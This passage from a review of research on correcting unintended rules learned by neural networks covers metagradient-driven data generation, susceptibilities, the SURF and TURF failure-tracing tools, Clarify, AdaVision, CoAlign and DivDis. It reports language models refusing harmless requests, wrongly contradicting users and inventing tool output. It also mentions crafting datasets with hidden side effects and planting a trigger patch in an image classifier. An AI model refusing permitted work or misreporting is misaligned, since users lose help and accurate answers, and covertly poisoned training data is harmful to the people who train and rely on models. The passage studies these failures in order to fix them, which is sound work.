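4. Each text's metagradient becomes its reward, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write texts like those with high rewards.

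Metagradients yield a separate reward for each text from a single training run. The obvious alternative, rewarding the generator with the trained copy's final score, yields one reward for the whole dataset, and Thrush and colleagues estimate that it could take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model.

Thrush and colleagues tested how precisely training data can control a model. In one experiment, training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the generator's rephrased articles changed a 21 × 21 patch of its weights so that the signs of the changes formed a QR code that a phone could scan. The generator wrote 98,304 texts per round for 200 rounds, almost 20 million in total, and they ran the experiment only once.

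A smaller version, in which the weights had to form a 6 × 7 picture of the number 67, compared generators trained with metagradients that covered 96, 8 or 1 steps. GPT-2 trained for 96 steps in every final test. Only the generator trained with 96-step metagradients produced a perfect picture, and only on a second attempt with a different sample of articles. When the goal was to shrink a set of weights, the generator trained with one-step metagradients stopped improving early. Both results are consistent with the example of the cow on the road, whose effect on the empty meadow appears only when the estimate covers more than one step.

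The training algorithm mattered even more than the number of steps. With plain gradient descent and a single step, the metagradient is the product of two gradients described above. With Adam, the algorithm that trains most language models, it also reflects how Adam rescales each weight's update by the size of recent gradients. Suppose an example's gradient is 0.5 for one weight and 0.01 for another. Plain gradient descent changes the first weight 50 times as much as the second, whereas Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount. Generators trained with Adam's metagradients reached their targets, while those trained with plain gradient descent's mostly didn't. Thrush and colleagues suggest that earlier results on influence functions may be worth re-examining, because those estimates typically ignore the training algorithm and the path of training.

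The test closest to ordinary corrective data had a target that people can read. The generator received English articles and was told to rephrase them, with no mention of any other language. The behaviour score was the target model's loss on passages in German, Spanish, French or Italian. With Adam, the generator learned to write its paraphrases in the language of those passages. The metagradients measured effects only one step ahead, but the researchers then trained the target model, Llama 3.2 Instruct, on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the generated text. The table gives the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on new passages.

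| Further training | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Texts from the generator before its training | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Texts from a generator trained with plain gradient descent | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Texts from a generator trained with Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Passages of the same kind as the test | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

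So scores from one step can identify data that still help after much longer training. The texts also improved a related model, Llama 3.2 Base, although the generator hadn't optimised them for it. But learning a language is an easy case for a one-step estimate, since German text lowers the loss on German at the first step and at later ones. The method is also less useful to a trainer who already has suitable passages, since training on them directly worked better (last row of the table).

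Thrush and colleagues also prove that their rewards approximate the true gradient of the generator's objective. One term in the error bound grows with the square root of the training length, so it doubles when training runs for four times as many steps. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and a convex loss. Neither assumption holds for the experiments that worked, so the main support for the method comes from those experiments.

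### Turning a behaviour into a number

A datamodel can use any score that the trainer can measure, but the one-step estimate, the standard influence function and dataset policy gradient need a behaviour score with a gradient. Many unwanted behaviours have no such score, because a person or another model has to read the answers and judge them. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, met this problem when they used dataset policy gradient to build datasets with hidden side effects. For each test prompt x, they wrote reference answers y⁺ that clearly showed the behaviour and neutral answers y⁻ that didn't. They then used the score

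Φ = average of [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Unlike a judge's verdict, this score has a gradient.

A trainer could use the same score for correction, with the intended rule's answers as y⁺ and the unintended rule's answers as y⁻. The prompts would have to be inputs on which the two rules disagree, since otherwise y⁺ and y⁻ would be the same. The trainer would therefore need critical examples before using the method. The trainer could then use it to find more data with the same effect, but not to discover which rule the network had learned.

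A high score also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. If a model gives the intended answer with probability 60% and the unintended one with probability 30%, the score is log 2, or 0.7. If the probabilities are 10% and 1%, the score rises to log 10, or 2.3, although the model gives a different answer 89% of the time. Ye and colleagues therefore used the score only to search for datasets. To evaluate the results, they trained models on the datasets, sampled answers and had a language model judge them. A second judge, not used in the search, then scored the answers again.

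### Choosing data by its effect on competing rules

Wang and Murfet look for training data that would produce a desired internal structure in a network, rather than desired answers. They call this task patterning and describe it as the reverse of interpretability, in which researchers examine a trained network to find out what internal structure the data produced.

Their method comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient λ. Consider all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Halving ε divides the volume of that region by about 2^λ, so a low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the log-odds of solution A against solution B are approximately

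n · (loss of B − loss of A) + (λ of B − λ of A) · log n

If both solutions fit the data equally well, the first term disappears and the learner assigns more probability to the one with the lower λ. A difference of 1 in λ multiplies the odds by about n. A trainer could therefore make an unintended rule less likely by choosing data that raise its λ, even if those data don't contradict it. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the correspondence between the two is a hypothesis with some support.

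A susceptibility is the rate at which a quantity such as λ changes when the training data shift slightly towards one example. Wang and Murfet estimate it by sampling weight settings near a trained solution, and measuring how the loss on that example varies together with the average loss. The susceptibilities form a matrix χ, with a row for each quantity and a column for each example. If dh lists the changes in the examples' weights and dμ the resulting changes in the quantities, then

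dμ = χ · dh, and so dh = χ† · dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired effect. With two competing rules, the solution is roughly to give more weight to examples that raise the λ of the unintended rule more than that of the intended one.

Wang and Murfet tested this on the bracket task from the previous section, where "nested" and "equal numbers" both fit the training strings. They compared the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in the three networks that most clearly followed each rule. Two types of string stood out, and both rules answer "no" to both types:

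- "Almost nested" strings, such as (()))), are correct apart from two extra closing brackets. The prediction was that they would raise the λ of "nested" and push training towards "equal numbers".
- "Almost equal" strings, such as )()), have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, with closing brackets tending to come early. The prediction was that they would raise the λ of "equal numbers" and push training towards "nested".

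The researchers replaced part of the "no" strings with extra strings of one type and trained 100 new networks on each dataset. On the critical strings, 100% accuracy means "nested" and 0% means "equal numbers". Average accuracy on these strings was 31% with the original data. With extra "almost nested" strings, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned "equal numbers". With extra "almost equal" strings, it rose to 50%.

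The teaching theory in the earlier sections does not account for this result. Neither type of string is a critical example, so adding them would not affect a learner that only eliminates rules. Yet adding them changed which of two rules the networks learned, even though both rules still fit the training examples.

Measurements on 15 of the original networks confirmed the intended mechanism for only one of the two shifts. The "almost nested" strings raised λ for "nested" and left it nearly unchanged for "equal numbers". The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise λ for "equal numbers", but they lowered it for both rules, and more for "nested", so the predicted outcome came about through a different mechanism. Wang and Murfet suspect that removing two thirds of the original "no" strings changed the data too much for a method based on infinitely small changes.

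The experiment also relied on having networks known to follow each rule, which a trainer usually lacks. The researchers had identified these networks by testing them on the critical strings. Anyone with those strings could label them "no" and add them to the training data, which would directly contradict "equal numbers". Data chosen by susceptibility would be most useful if the trainer could tell the two rules apart without the critical strings, or had a few critical examples for testing but couldn't get enough for training.

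In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet changed the strength of a known mechanism in a language model with 3 million parameters. The mechanism, called the induction circuit, continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it the first time. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, and multiplied those tokens' weight in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, the circuit almost entirely failed to form, and with higher weights it formed earlier and more strongly. Setting the weight to 0 also changed the network's responses to numbers and word endings, and every reweighted network they compared predicted the original data somewhat less well than the network trained with normal token weights.

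Calculating the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the network. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to improve for larger networks, because training compute grows with the square of the network's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of examples grows only linearly. But larger networks also train on more data, so scoring every token, as in this experiment, would cancel much of that improvement. They propose training a separate model to predict the scores.

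AISI's list of open problems includes whether susceptibilities can identify the change in training data that would produce a target change in behaviour. Wang and Murfet give a first positive answer for very small networks. In the bracket task, the researchers already knew both rules, but for larger networks the trainer would also need to know what the measurements refer to. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that the measurements can be repeated automatically for every part of a network, but can't by themselves identify the computation behind a change.

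## How can the rule a network has learned be found without a list of candidates?

A trainer who cannot list the rules a network might hold can still study what the network gets wrong. Even finding the mistakes is hard with a large language model, because users send it far more kinds of prompt than any tester can think of. Murray and colleagues, who found the model that rejected the sum 5 + 8 = 13, built one program that searches for such mistakes and another that looks for their source in the training data.

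Some mistakes that language models make come from post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. Each dataset also has accidental patterns. If the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code.

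### Searching for failures automatically

The search program, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), starts from a written description of a failure, such as telling users that they are wrong when they are right. It also has a long list of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions like "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars". Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws up to five attributes at random for each new prompt, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
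2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the failure. Scores above 70 are for unambiguous failures.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and gives each attribute a new weight, which is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it.

In the first round, the program is equally likely to draw any attribute. In later rounds, its chance of drawing an attribute is proportional to that attribute's weight. Suppose it has kept three prompts. The first is formal, mentions cars and scored 90, the second is formal and scored 80, and the third asks for a list and scored 40. "Formal" then has a weight of 170 (90 + 80), "cars" 90 and "list" 40, so the next draw has a 57% chance of picking "formal".

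A single search narrows quickly because any attribute missing from all the kept prompts gets a weight of zero. Different searches end up with different kinds of prompt, so Murray and colleagues typically run 15 in parallel, each for up to 20 rounds.

They applied SURF to Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and to six commercial models that were current in late 2025. For each model and failure, the searches ended with 75 selected answers. The table gives the percentage of these answers that showed the failure.

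| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs, such as distress | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
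| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |

These percentages describe the 75 worst cases the searches found, not how often ordinary users meet the failures. At the typical settings, 15 searches of 5 to 20 rounds generate between 27,000 and 108,000 prompts, so a figure of 100% means that at least 75 of those prompts produced the failure. Murray and colleagues say a low figure may mean that the models really are better at knowing when to use mathematics, or that the search worked less well for that failure. They also took the attributes from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may have made that model's failures easier to find.

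The failures were repeatable, however. The researchers reworded 45 of the top prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The failure rate was generally tens of percent, except in the search for unneeded mathematics. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation with Claude, reduced the rate considerably but did not eliminate the failures.

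A trainer can have plenty of critical examples and still be unable to state the rule that the model follows. For example, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about the sum 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". It always rejected "Does 2+5=7?" and always accepted "Can 2+5=7?". The researchers found no clear pattern in the wording. When they varied the numbers instead, the model rejected most small sums but tended to accept those where the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other.

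SURF also finds only the kind of failure that someone has described to it. In some of Tülu 3's training examples, the response to a plain question is a story. A parent who asks how to get a child interested in reading, for instance, receives a tale called "Alex's Literary Adventure". The trained model also answers short factual questions with fiction about 8% of the time on the prompts the researchers tried. A search for unneeded code would miss those answers because it would give them a low score.

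### Tracing a failure to the training data

Knowing which training examples taught a behaviour can reveal the cue that triggers it. The second program, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), looks for such examples by comparing descriptions of texts. Unlike the influence functions in the previous section, it does not use gradients.

Before any tracing, a language model lists ten attributes for each prompt and each answer in the training data. TURF converts every attribute into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for attributes with similar meanings, and sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. For instance, "informal tone" and "casual register" fall into the same cluster.

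Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model replies with a long answer full of code. TURF then works backwards:

1. A language model lists ten attributes of the bad answer without knowing what was wrong with it. A second language model, which does know, picks the three most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of those three, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data.
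3. It looks up the prompts that belong to those training answers and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs among them.
4. It compares the counts for the attributes of the user's own prompt. The attribute with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In the mergesort case, the cluster for prompts that mention a programming concept had 847 hits out of 1,000, compared with 312 for Python and 3 for Korean, so the mention of a programming concept is the suspected trigger. The first step uses two language models because a single model that was told about the failure tended to write descriptions like "didn't follow instructions", which don't help find similar training answers.

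One failure that SURF found in Tülu 3 was replying with code to formally worded prompts that didn't ask for any. TURF's suspected trigger, "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", had 831 hits out of 1,000. A word count supports this, since "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Both "write code when the user asks for it" and "write code when the user says elucidate" fit most of these examples. A critical example would be a formally worded question about history, answered in ordinary prose.

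Tülu 3 also sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' language models, including Claude. Its training data contain about 940,000 prompts, of which 220 are about its own identity. TURF traced the claim to questions about who created an AI model, with 212 hits, a low count only because so few such prompts exist. If the training questions are only about the model's own maker, the rules "Ai2 made me" and "Ai2 makes language models" give the same answers. Ai2 started from Llama 3.1, whose training data run to December 2023, nine months after Anthropic announced Claude, so those data probably included the right answer. The 220 prompts were still enough to teach the broader rule.

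TURF's counts are only correlations, and they don't adjust for how common a feature is overall. If 60% of all training prompts shared some feature, it would get around 600 hits for almost any failure. A trainer can test a suspected cue by adding it to prompts where it should make no difference. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. 65% of that dataset's answers use sympy, a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the package's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their content, the model used sympy 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

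A second test of this kind compared Tülu 3 with Qwen2-7B, a model trained on different data. Tülu 3's training data contain extraction tasks with headings such as "Context:" and answers of a word or two. When the researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B's accuracy hardly changed, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder.

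Retraining is a stronger test. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears with such problems more than 100,000 times in its training data, and models retrained on data without the phrase never used it. Murray and colleagues also retrained models to confirm why Tülu 3 rejects some true facts, a case the next section covers.

All of this requires access to the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. TURF also searches only the supervised examples, which pair a prompt with an answer to imitate, although Tülu 3 was then trained in two further stages, using preferences and rewards. Those stages generally did not remove the unintended behaviours, but they strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers could not predict which.

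### Asking people to describe the mistake

People can often see what a set of mistakes has in common. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses such observations directly in training. The system shows a user held-out pictures of one class, with the correctly classified ones on the left and the misclassified ones on the right. If a network that should tell squares from ovals relies on colour instead, the user might see blue squares on the left and red ones on the right. The user would then complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it" with "red".

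The system uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image, to find the pictures that match the description. Every picture whose fit is above a threshold counts as a match. The system shows the user the matching and non-matching pictures, with a score from 0 to 1 for how well the description separates the errors from the correct answers. If the score is low, the user can try another description.

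The system then applies the same test to the training pictures of that class, which gives two subsets, D₁ with the matching pictures and D₂ with the rest. It retrains the network's last layer to minimise

max(average loss on D₁, average loss on D₂)

Suppose 5 of 100 training squares are red, with an average loss of 2, and the other 95 are blue, with an average loss of 0.1. Ordinary training minimises the overall average, which is 0.195, so the red squares have little influence. The new loss is the red squares' average, 2, so training can lower it only by improving on them. In effect, this reweights the existing pictures, so it cannot help if none of the training squares are red.

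In the main experiment, 26 people without special expertise used the system on two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, spending under three minutes on each. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious cue is gender. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup the network handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. The table shows worst-group and average accuracy in percent.

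| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Ordinary, with classes balanced | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, mean over participants | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Method that also uses labels for the spurious cue | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

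Lee, Lam and colleagues report an average gain of 17.1% in worst-group accuracy but don't name the baseline. Judging by their table, the gain seems to depend heavily on which baseline is used. The mean gain across participants was 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 52.6 on CelebA over ordinary training, and 21.2 and 17.9 points, respectively, over balanced training. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was also 12 points lower than with ordinary training.

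The participants' results are also somewhat inflated, because each person was scored only on the description that gave their highest worst-group accuracy. A trainer could identify that description only if they already knew the subgroups of some pictures.

On Waterbirds, many participants wrote "forest", "trees" or "water", which point to the background. Others wrote "birds", which describes the class rather than the mistake. On CelebA, some noticed that the networks often misclassified people with bleached or dark blond hair, a problem the researchers hadn't known about. But some participants noticed only obvious things, such as a large object in the picture. A mistake that depends on a fine texture, or that only a radiologist would recognise, would be hard to find this way, and CLIP might not be able to match the description even if someone wrote it.

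In a separate test, the researchers used the system themselves on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found 31 subgroups on which a network did badly. For example, the network recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 subgroups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points, so identifying the mistakes was not enough to correct most of them.

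Bias-to-Text, an automatic method that extracts keywords from captions of misclassified pictures, was worse at finding difficult subgroups. Its keywords often just described the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. The network already classified 45.2% of the pictures in the Bias-to-Text subgroups correctly, and retraining with the keywords lowered this slightly, to 44.3%.

### Looking for failures outside the dataset

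Clarify can show users only the pictures in an existing dataset, but adaptive testing lets them search beyond it. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, an adaptive testing tool for images based on AdaTest, Ribeiro and Lundberg's earlier tool for text.

The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks the network's answers for some of them as right or wrong. For the next search, AdaVision combines the embedding of the topic with those of up to three marked pictures, favouring ones the network got wrong, so that the results become more like those pictures. The language model GPT-3 also suggests new topics, based on those that produced many failures.

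In tests, 40 people who had taken graduate courses in the field found nearly twice as many failures as they did with a version that searched by topic name only. For example, they found that a leading image classifier predicted "microwave" for pictures of kitchen counters without one and "cauldron" for pictures of witches' hats.

Gao and colleagues also compared the users' topics with those of Domino, a program that automatically groups a network's errors and writes a caption for each group. The classifier failed on 28% of new pictures that matched the users' topics, but on only 7% or 9% of those that matched Domino's captions, depending on how Domino wrote them. One caption described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom. The original errors may well have fitted that description, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that did. Users see new examples of a topic, so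 they can immediately check whether their description has captured the cause.

The pictures can also serve as corrective data. The researchers fine-tuned the classifier on 600 of them, 20 from each of 30 topics, and its accuracy on other pictures from the same topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Fine-tuning on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised accuracy to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on finding the failures.

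The researchers also tested the classifier on 19 contrasting topics, such as kitchens that do contain a microwave, to check that it hadn't just stopped predicting "microwave". Accuracy on these topics was 91.3% before the correction and 91.9% after, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. The test covered only six kinds of object and one round of correction.

### Comparing the network with a small local model

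A user who labels a few examples may not know where else the network fails, or whether the examples suggest a wrong rule. *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) addresses both problems with a system called CoAlign. The user picks a topic, such as sentences that mention religion, and labels a few examples. CoAlign trains a small local model on those examples alone and compares it with the global model, the network that the user wants to correct. GPT-3 writes more sentences on the topic, and the user labels mainly those on which the two models disagree. CoAlign then trains whichever model was wrong on the user's label.

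A small calculation in the paper shows why disagreement is informative. A learner scores the input (x₁, x₂, x₃) as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, using the smallest numbers θ that fit its examples. The original data are one example, the input (0, 1, 1) with the right answer 2. The user's topic covers inputs with x₁ = x₂, and the user supplies (1, 1, 0), also with the answer 2.

| Learner | θ | Score for (0, 0, 1) |
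|---|---|---|
| Local, trained on the user's example | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Global, trained on both examples | (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) | 2/3 |
| Global, after the user labels (0, 0, 1) as 0 | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |

Both learners fit the user's example, but they disagreed about whether the third feature counts. The user resolved this by giving the input (0, 0, 1) a score of 0, which changed the global learner. Any other score would have changed the local learner instead. Neither the user nor the program had to identify the global learner's mistake in advance.

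Khani and Ribeiro tested the system on product reviews, starting with ten chosen to mislead the model. Every mention of battery life was positive and every mention of skin was negative, so the rule "battery means positive" fitted all ten. The model at first classified 82.6% of a realistic mixture of battery and skin reviews correctly, and this rose to 94.5% after five rounds of ten new reviews each. Adding the same number of reviews with the misleading pattern instead lowered accuracy to 80.7%. GPT-3 soon began to write reviews without the pattern, because the local and global models disagreed on those. A larger model supplied the labels in place of a person.

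In another test, Khani and Ribeiro started with a network that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Users of AdaTest had already corrected it until they could hardly find more failures. CoAlign quickly exposed five more kinds of mistake in each of six topics. The network had learned from examples that becoming "a positive person" means the same as becoming "a person who is not negative", but it now also treated becoming "a mysterious person" and becoming "someone with no mystery" as the same.

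Corrections to one topic can also undo those to another. For two topics that seemed likely to conflict, the researchers looked at 50 sentences from the first topic that the network answered differently after learning the second. With AdaTest's data, 24 of the answers had gone from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. With CoAlign's data, the figures were 7 and 5.

CoAlign will miss a mistake if the local and global models both make it, so it also shows the user some sentences on which the models agree, though fewer as the local model improves. The user still has to think of the topic and provide the first examples. In a pilot with four people, the sentences the models disagreed on eventually became so difficult that the users no longer knew the right answer. The trainer's intended rule is then incomplete, and more examples can't reveal what it should be.

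### Training rivals that disagree

A program can also produce the disagreement without a user naming a topic. In the method of Lee, Yao and Finn, called DivDis, one network has several output layers, or heads, each of which computes its own rule. The method needs labelled training data and a second set of pictures without labels, which should include kinds that are missing from the training data. It minimises

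Σ loss of head i on the labelled data + λ · Σ I(head i, head j) on the unlabelled data

where the second sum runs over pairs of heads and λ sets its importance. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. For yes/no answers it is 0 if the answers are independent, and at most 1 bit. A further term can keep each head's share of "yes" answers near an expected value, so that no head gives the same answer to everything.

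Penalising agreement directly would not work as well, because a head could avoid the penalty by always giving the opposite answer to another head on the unlabelled pictures while still using exactly the same feature. The mutual information between the two heads would be as high as if they always agreed.

In the picture problem, four rules fit the training data. If the unlabelled pictures are split evenly among the four kinds, some of the possible pairs of heads compare as follows.

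| Pair of heads | Pictures on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal", "grass" | cow on a road, empty meadow | 0 bits |
| "Animal and grass", "animal or grass" | cow on a road, empty meadow | 0.12 bits |
| "Animal", "animal or grass" | empty meadow | 0.31 bits |
| "Animal", "animal" | none | 1 bit |

The loss therefore favours one head that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the grass. To choose between them, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how strongly the heads disagree, obtains correct labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. DivDis finds these pictures, which are critical examples for the pair, without anyone having to suggest grass as a possible rule.

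Training several networks separately does not produce different rules, because they all tend to settle on the same easy one. Lee, Yao and Finn removed every bird on the "wrong" background from the Waterbirds training data. The better of two separately trained networks then reached a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%, while the better of two DivDis heads, chosen in the same way, reached 82.4%. With labels for four of the unlabelled pictures, DivDis did better than two methods that fine-tuned on 128 labelled ones.

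Sometimes the trainer can choose a head without asking for any answers. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the training data always paired cars with 0 and trucks with 1. Visualising the pixels each head relied on showed that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph. A trainer who wanted a vehicle classifier could pick the head that used the photograph after looking at a single training picture.

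The benchmark HappyFaces poses a similar problem. Its labelled pictures show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". The trainer might want a model that classifies either the expression or the word, so the program has to produce both classifiers and then ask a person about a mixed picture, such as a smiling face with "SAD" on it. The difficulty depends on what share of the unlabelled pictures are mixed, and DivDis tends to do best when about half are.

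This happens because the loss penalises mutual information between the heads. When half the pictures are mixed, expression and word are independent, so the correct pair of heads has zero mutual information. When only a tenth are mixed, the expression predicts the word 90% of the time, and the same pair has 0.53 bits of mutual information. Training can then lower the loss by pushing the heads away from the two real features. This may also be why DivDis did poorly on CelebA, where hair colour and gender are correlated. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an earlier method, but that method fell to 40.6% when the researchers tuned it without subgroup labels.

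If none of the unlabelled pictures is mixed, the method cannot distinguish the useful pair of heads from a pair that differs in some irrelevant way. It can also find at most one rule per head, so with two heads it can find only two, and a real dataset may allow many more.

DivDis also doesn't identify the rule that an existing network has learned, since it trains new heads and keeps the best. Suppose the heads have learned "animal" and "grass", but a network already in use follows "animal or grass". The cow on the road is enough to choose the right head, but it would not correct the old network, because that network already answers yes. To correct it, the trainer would have to include the old network in the comparison, as CoAlign does, and look for pictures on which it disagrees with the chosen head, such as the empty meadow.

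## Do targeted examples correct networks better than ordinary data?

Further training on almost any relevant data can help a network, so an improvement after corrective training may have little to do with the corrections. In Gao and colleagues' test of AdaVision, training on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects gave about half the improvement of training on 600 pictures of known failures. A fair test therefore compares targeted examples with the same number of ordinary ones. Ideally, the ordinary examples differ from the targeted ones only in that they don't contradict the unintended rule.

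### A patch that stands for "automobile"

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, ran such a test on an image classifier in which they had planted the mistake. They first trained a small network normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then continued training with a faint 4 × 4 pixel patch in the lower right corner of every automobile picture, keeping all the labels correct.

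The network came to rely on the patch. On 9,000 test pictures of things other than automobiles, adding the patch changed 33.5% of its answers, compared with 1.2% before training with the patch. It also recognised only 48.3% of automobiles without the patch. An automobile without the patch is like the cow on the road in the animal and grass problem, and another object with the patch is like the empty meadow.

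The researchers then trained the network further on 10, 50 or 200 chosen pictures. About half were correctly labelled pictures of other objects with the patch, and the rest were pictures of automobiles without it. One control group of networks received the same pictures and labels without the patches, another received random pictures, and a third received no further training. Each round of correction made five passes, and each pass also replayed 5,000 training pictures. The table gives the percentage of answers that the patch still changed afterwards.

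| Chosen pictures | With patched counterexamples | Same pictures, no patches | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8 | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 24.8 | 24.3 |
| 200 | 5.8 | 25.7 | 25.4 |

Both kinds of ordinary picture lowered the figure by 8 or 9 points, however many there were. Those points probably came from the replayed pictures, which all the retrained networks saw. With patched pictures, the figure fell by a further 5 points for 10 pictures, 15 for 50 and 20 for 200. Additional pictures therefore helped less and less, and even 200 left the network almost five times as sensitive to the patch as it was originally.

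The advantage at 50 pictures appeared in all five networks trained from different seeds. The p-value was 1/32, the lowest the test can give with five networks. Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, but the patched pictures may not have caused the increase, because the control set contained the same automobiles without patches. When the researchers gave the same corrections to networks that had never learned the patch rule, overall accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point.

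### Where the missing evidence lies

Zhang and colleagues' other experiment shows that ordinary data can fail completely. A program searched a five-dimensional space for the location with the highest value, using a statistical model of its observations so far. The space contained a broad region A, which was easy to find, and a narrow, remote region B. The average true value was about 0.67 around A and 0.73 around B. After 332 observations, 300 of which the program had chosen itself, the model ranked A above B.

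The researchers ran the search 20 times and dropped one run in which the search found a third region better than A. They added a few true values to the history of each of the other 19 runs and refitted the model. The table gives the number of runs in which the refitted model ranked B above A.

| Added observations | Random locations | Locations near B | Starting from the exact centre of B |
|---|---|---|---|
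| 1 | 0 | 13 | 19 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 19 |
| 5 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Random observations failed because they almost never land near a narrow region in five dimensions. If B covered a fifth of the range in each dimension, it would fill 1/3,125 of the space, and the chance that at least one of ten random locations fell inside it would be about 0.3%.

To check that observations near B don't make any model prefer B, the researchers built a second world with the same 332 observations, in which A really was better. None of the additions reversed the correct ranking there. Although the model's ranking of A and B improved in the first world, its average error across the whole space did not.

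In both experiments, the researchers knew the error in advance. They had planted the patch, and they knew which two regions to compare. The results therefore show the value of targeted examples to a trainer who has already diagnosed the mistake. Tools such as SURF and Clarify address the separate problem of finding the mistake.

### Teaching a language model that some inventions are real

Murray and colleagues studied an error that nobody had introduced deliberately. Tülu 3's training data include about 11,000 prompts meant to teach it to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of these ask about an invention and name the wrong inventor, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the training answer is that he didn't. Since the named inventor is always wrong, these examples fit both the rule "reject false claims about inventions" and the rule "reject questions of this form". Tülu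 3 learned something close to the second rule, and wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Those 250 prompts make up less than 0.03% of the 940,000 in the training data. To see how much they mattered, the researchers trained new models with different numbers of them, and with different numbers of questions about true inventions, paired with answers that accept the inventions as real. Removing prompts about false inventions made the models less likely to reject true ones, and so did adding questions about true inventions. All of the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, as the original prompts were meant to teach them to do.

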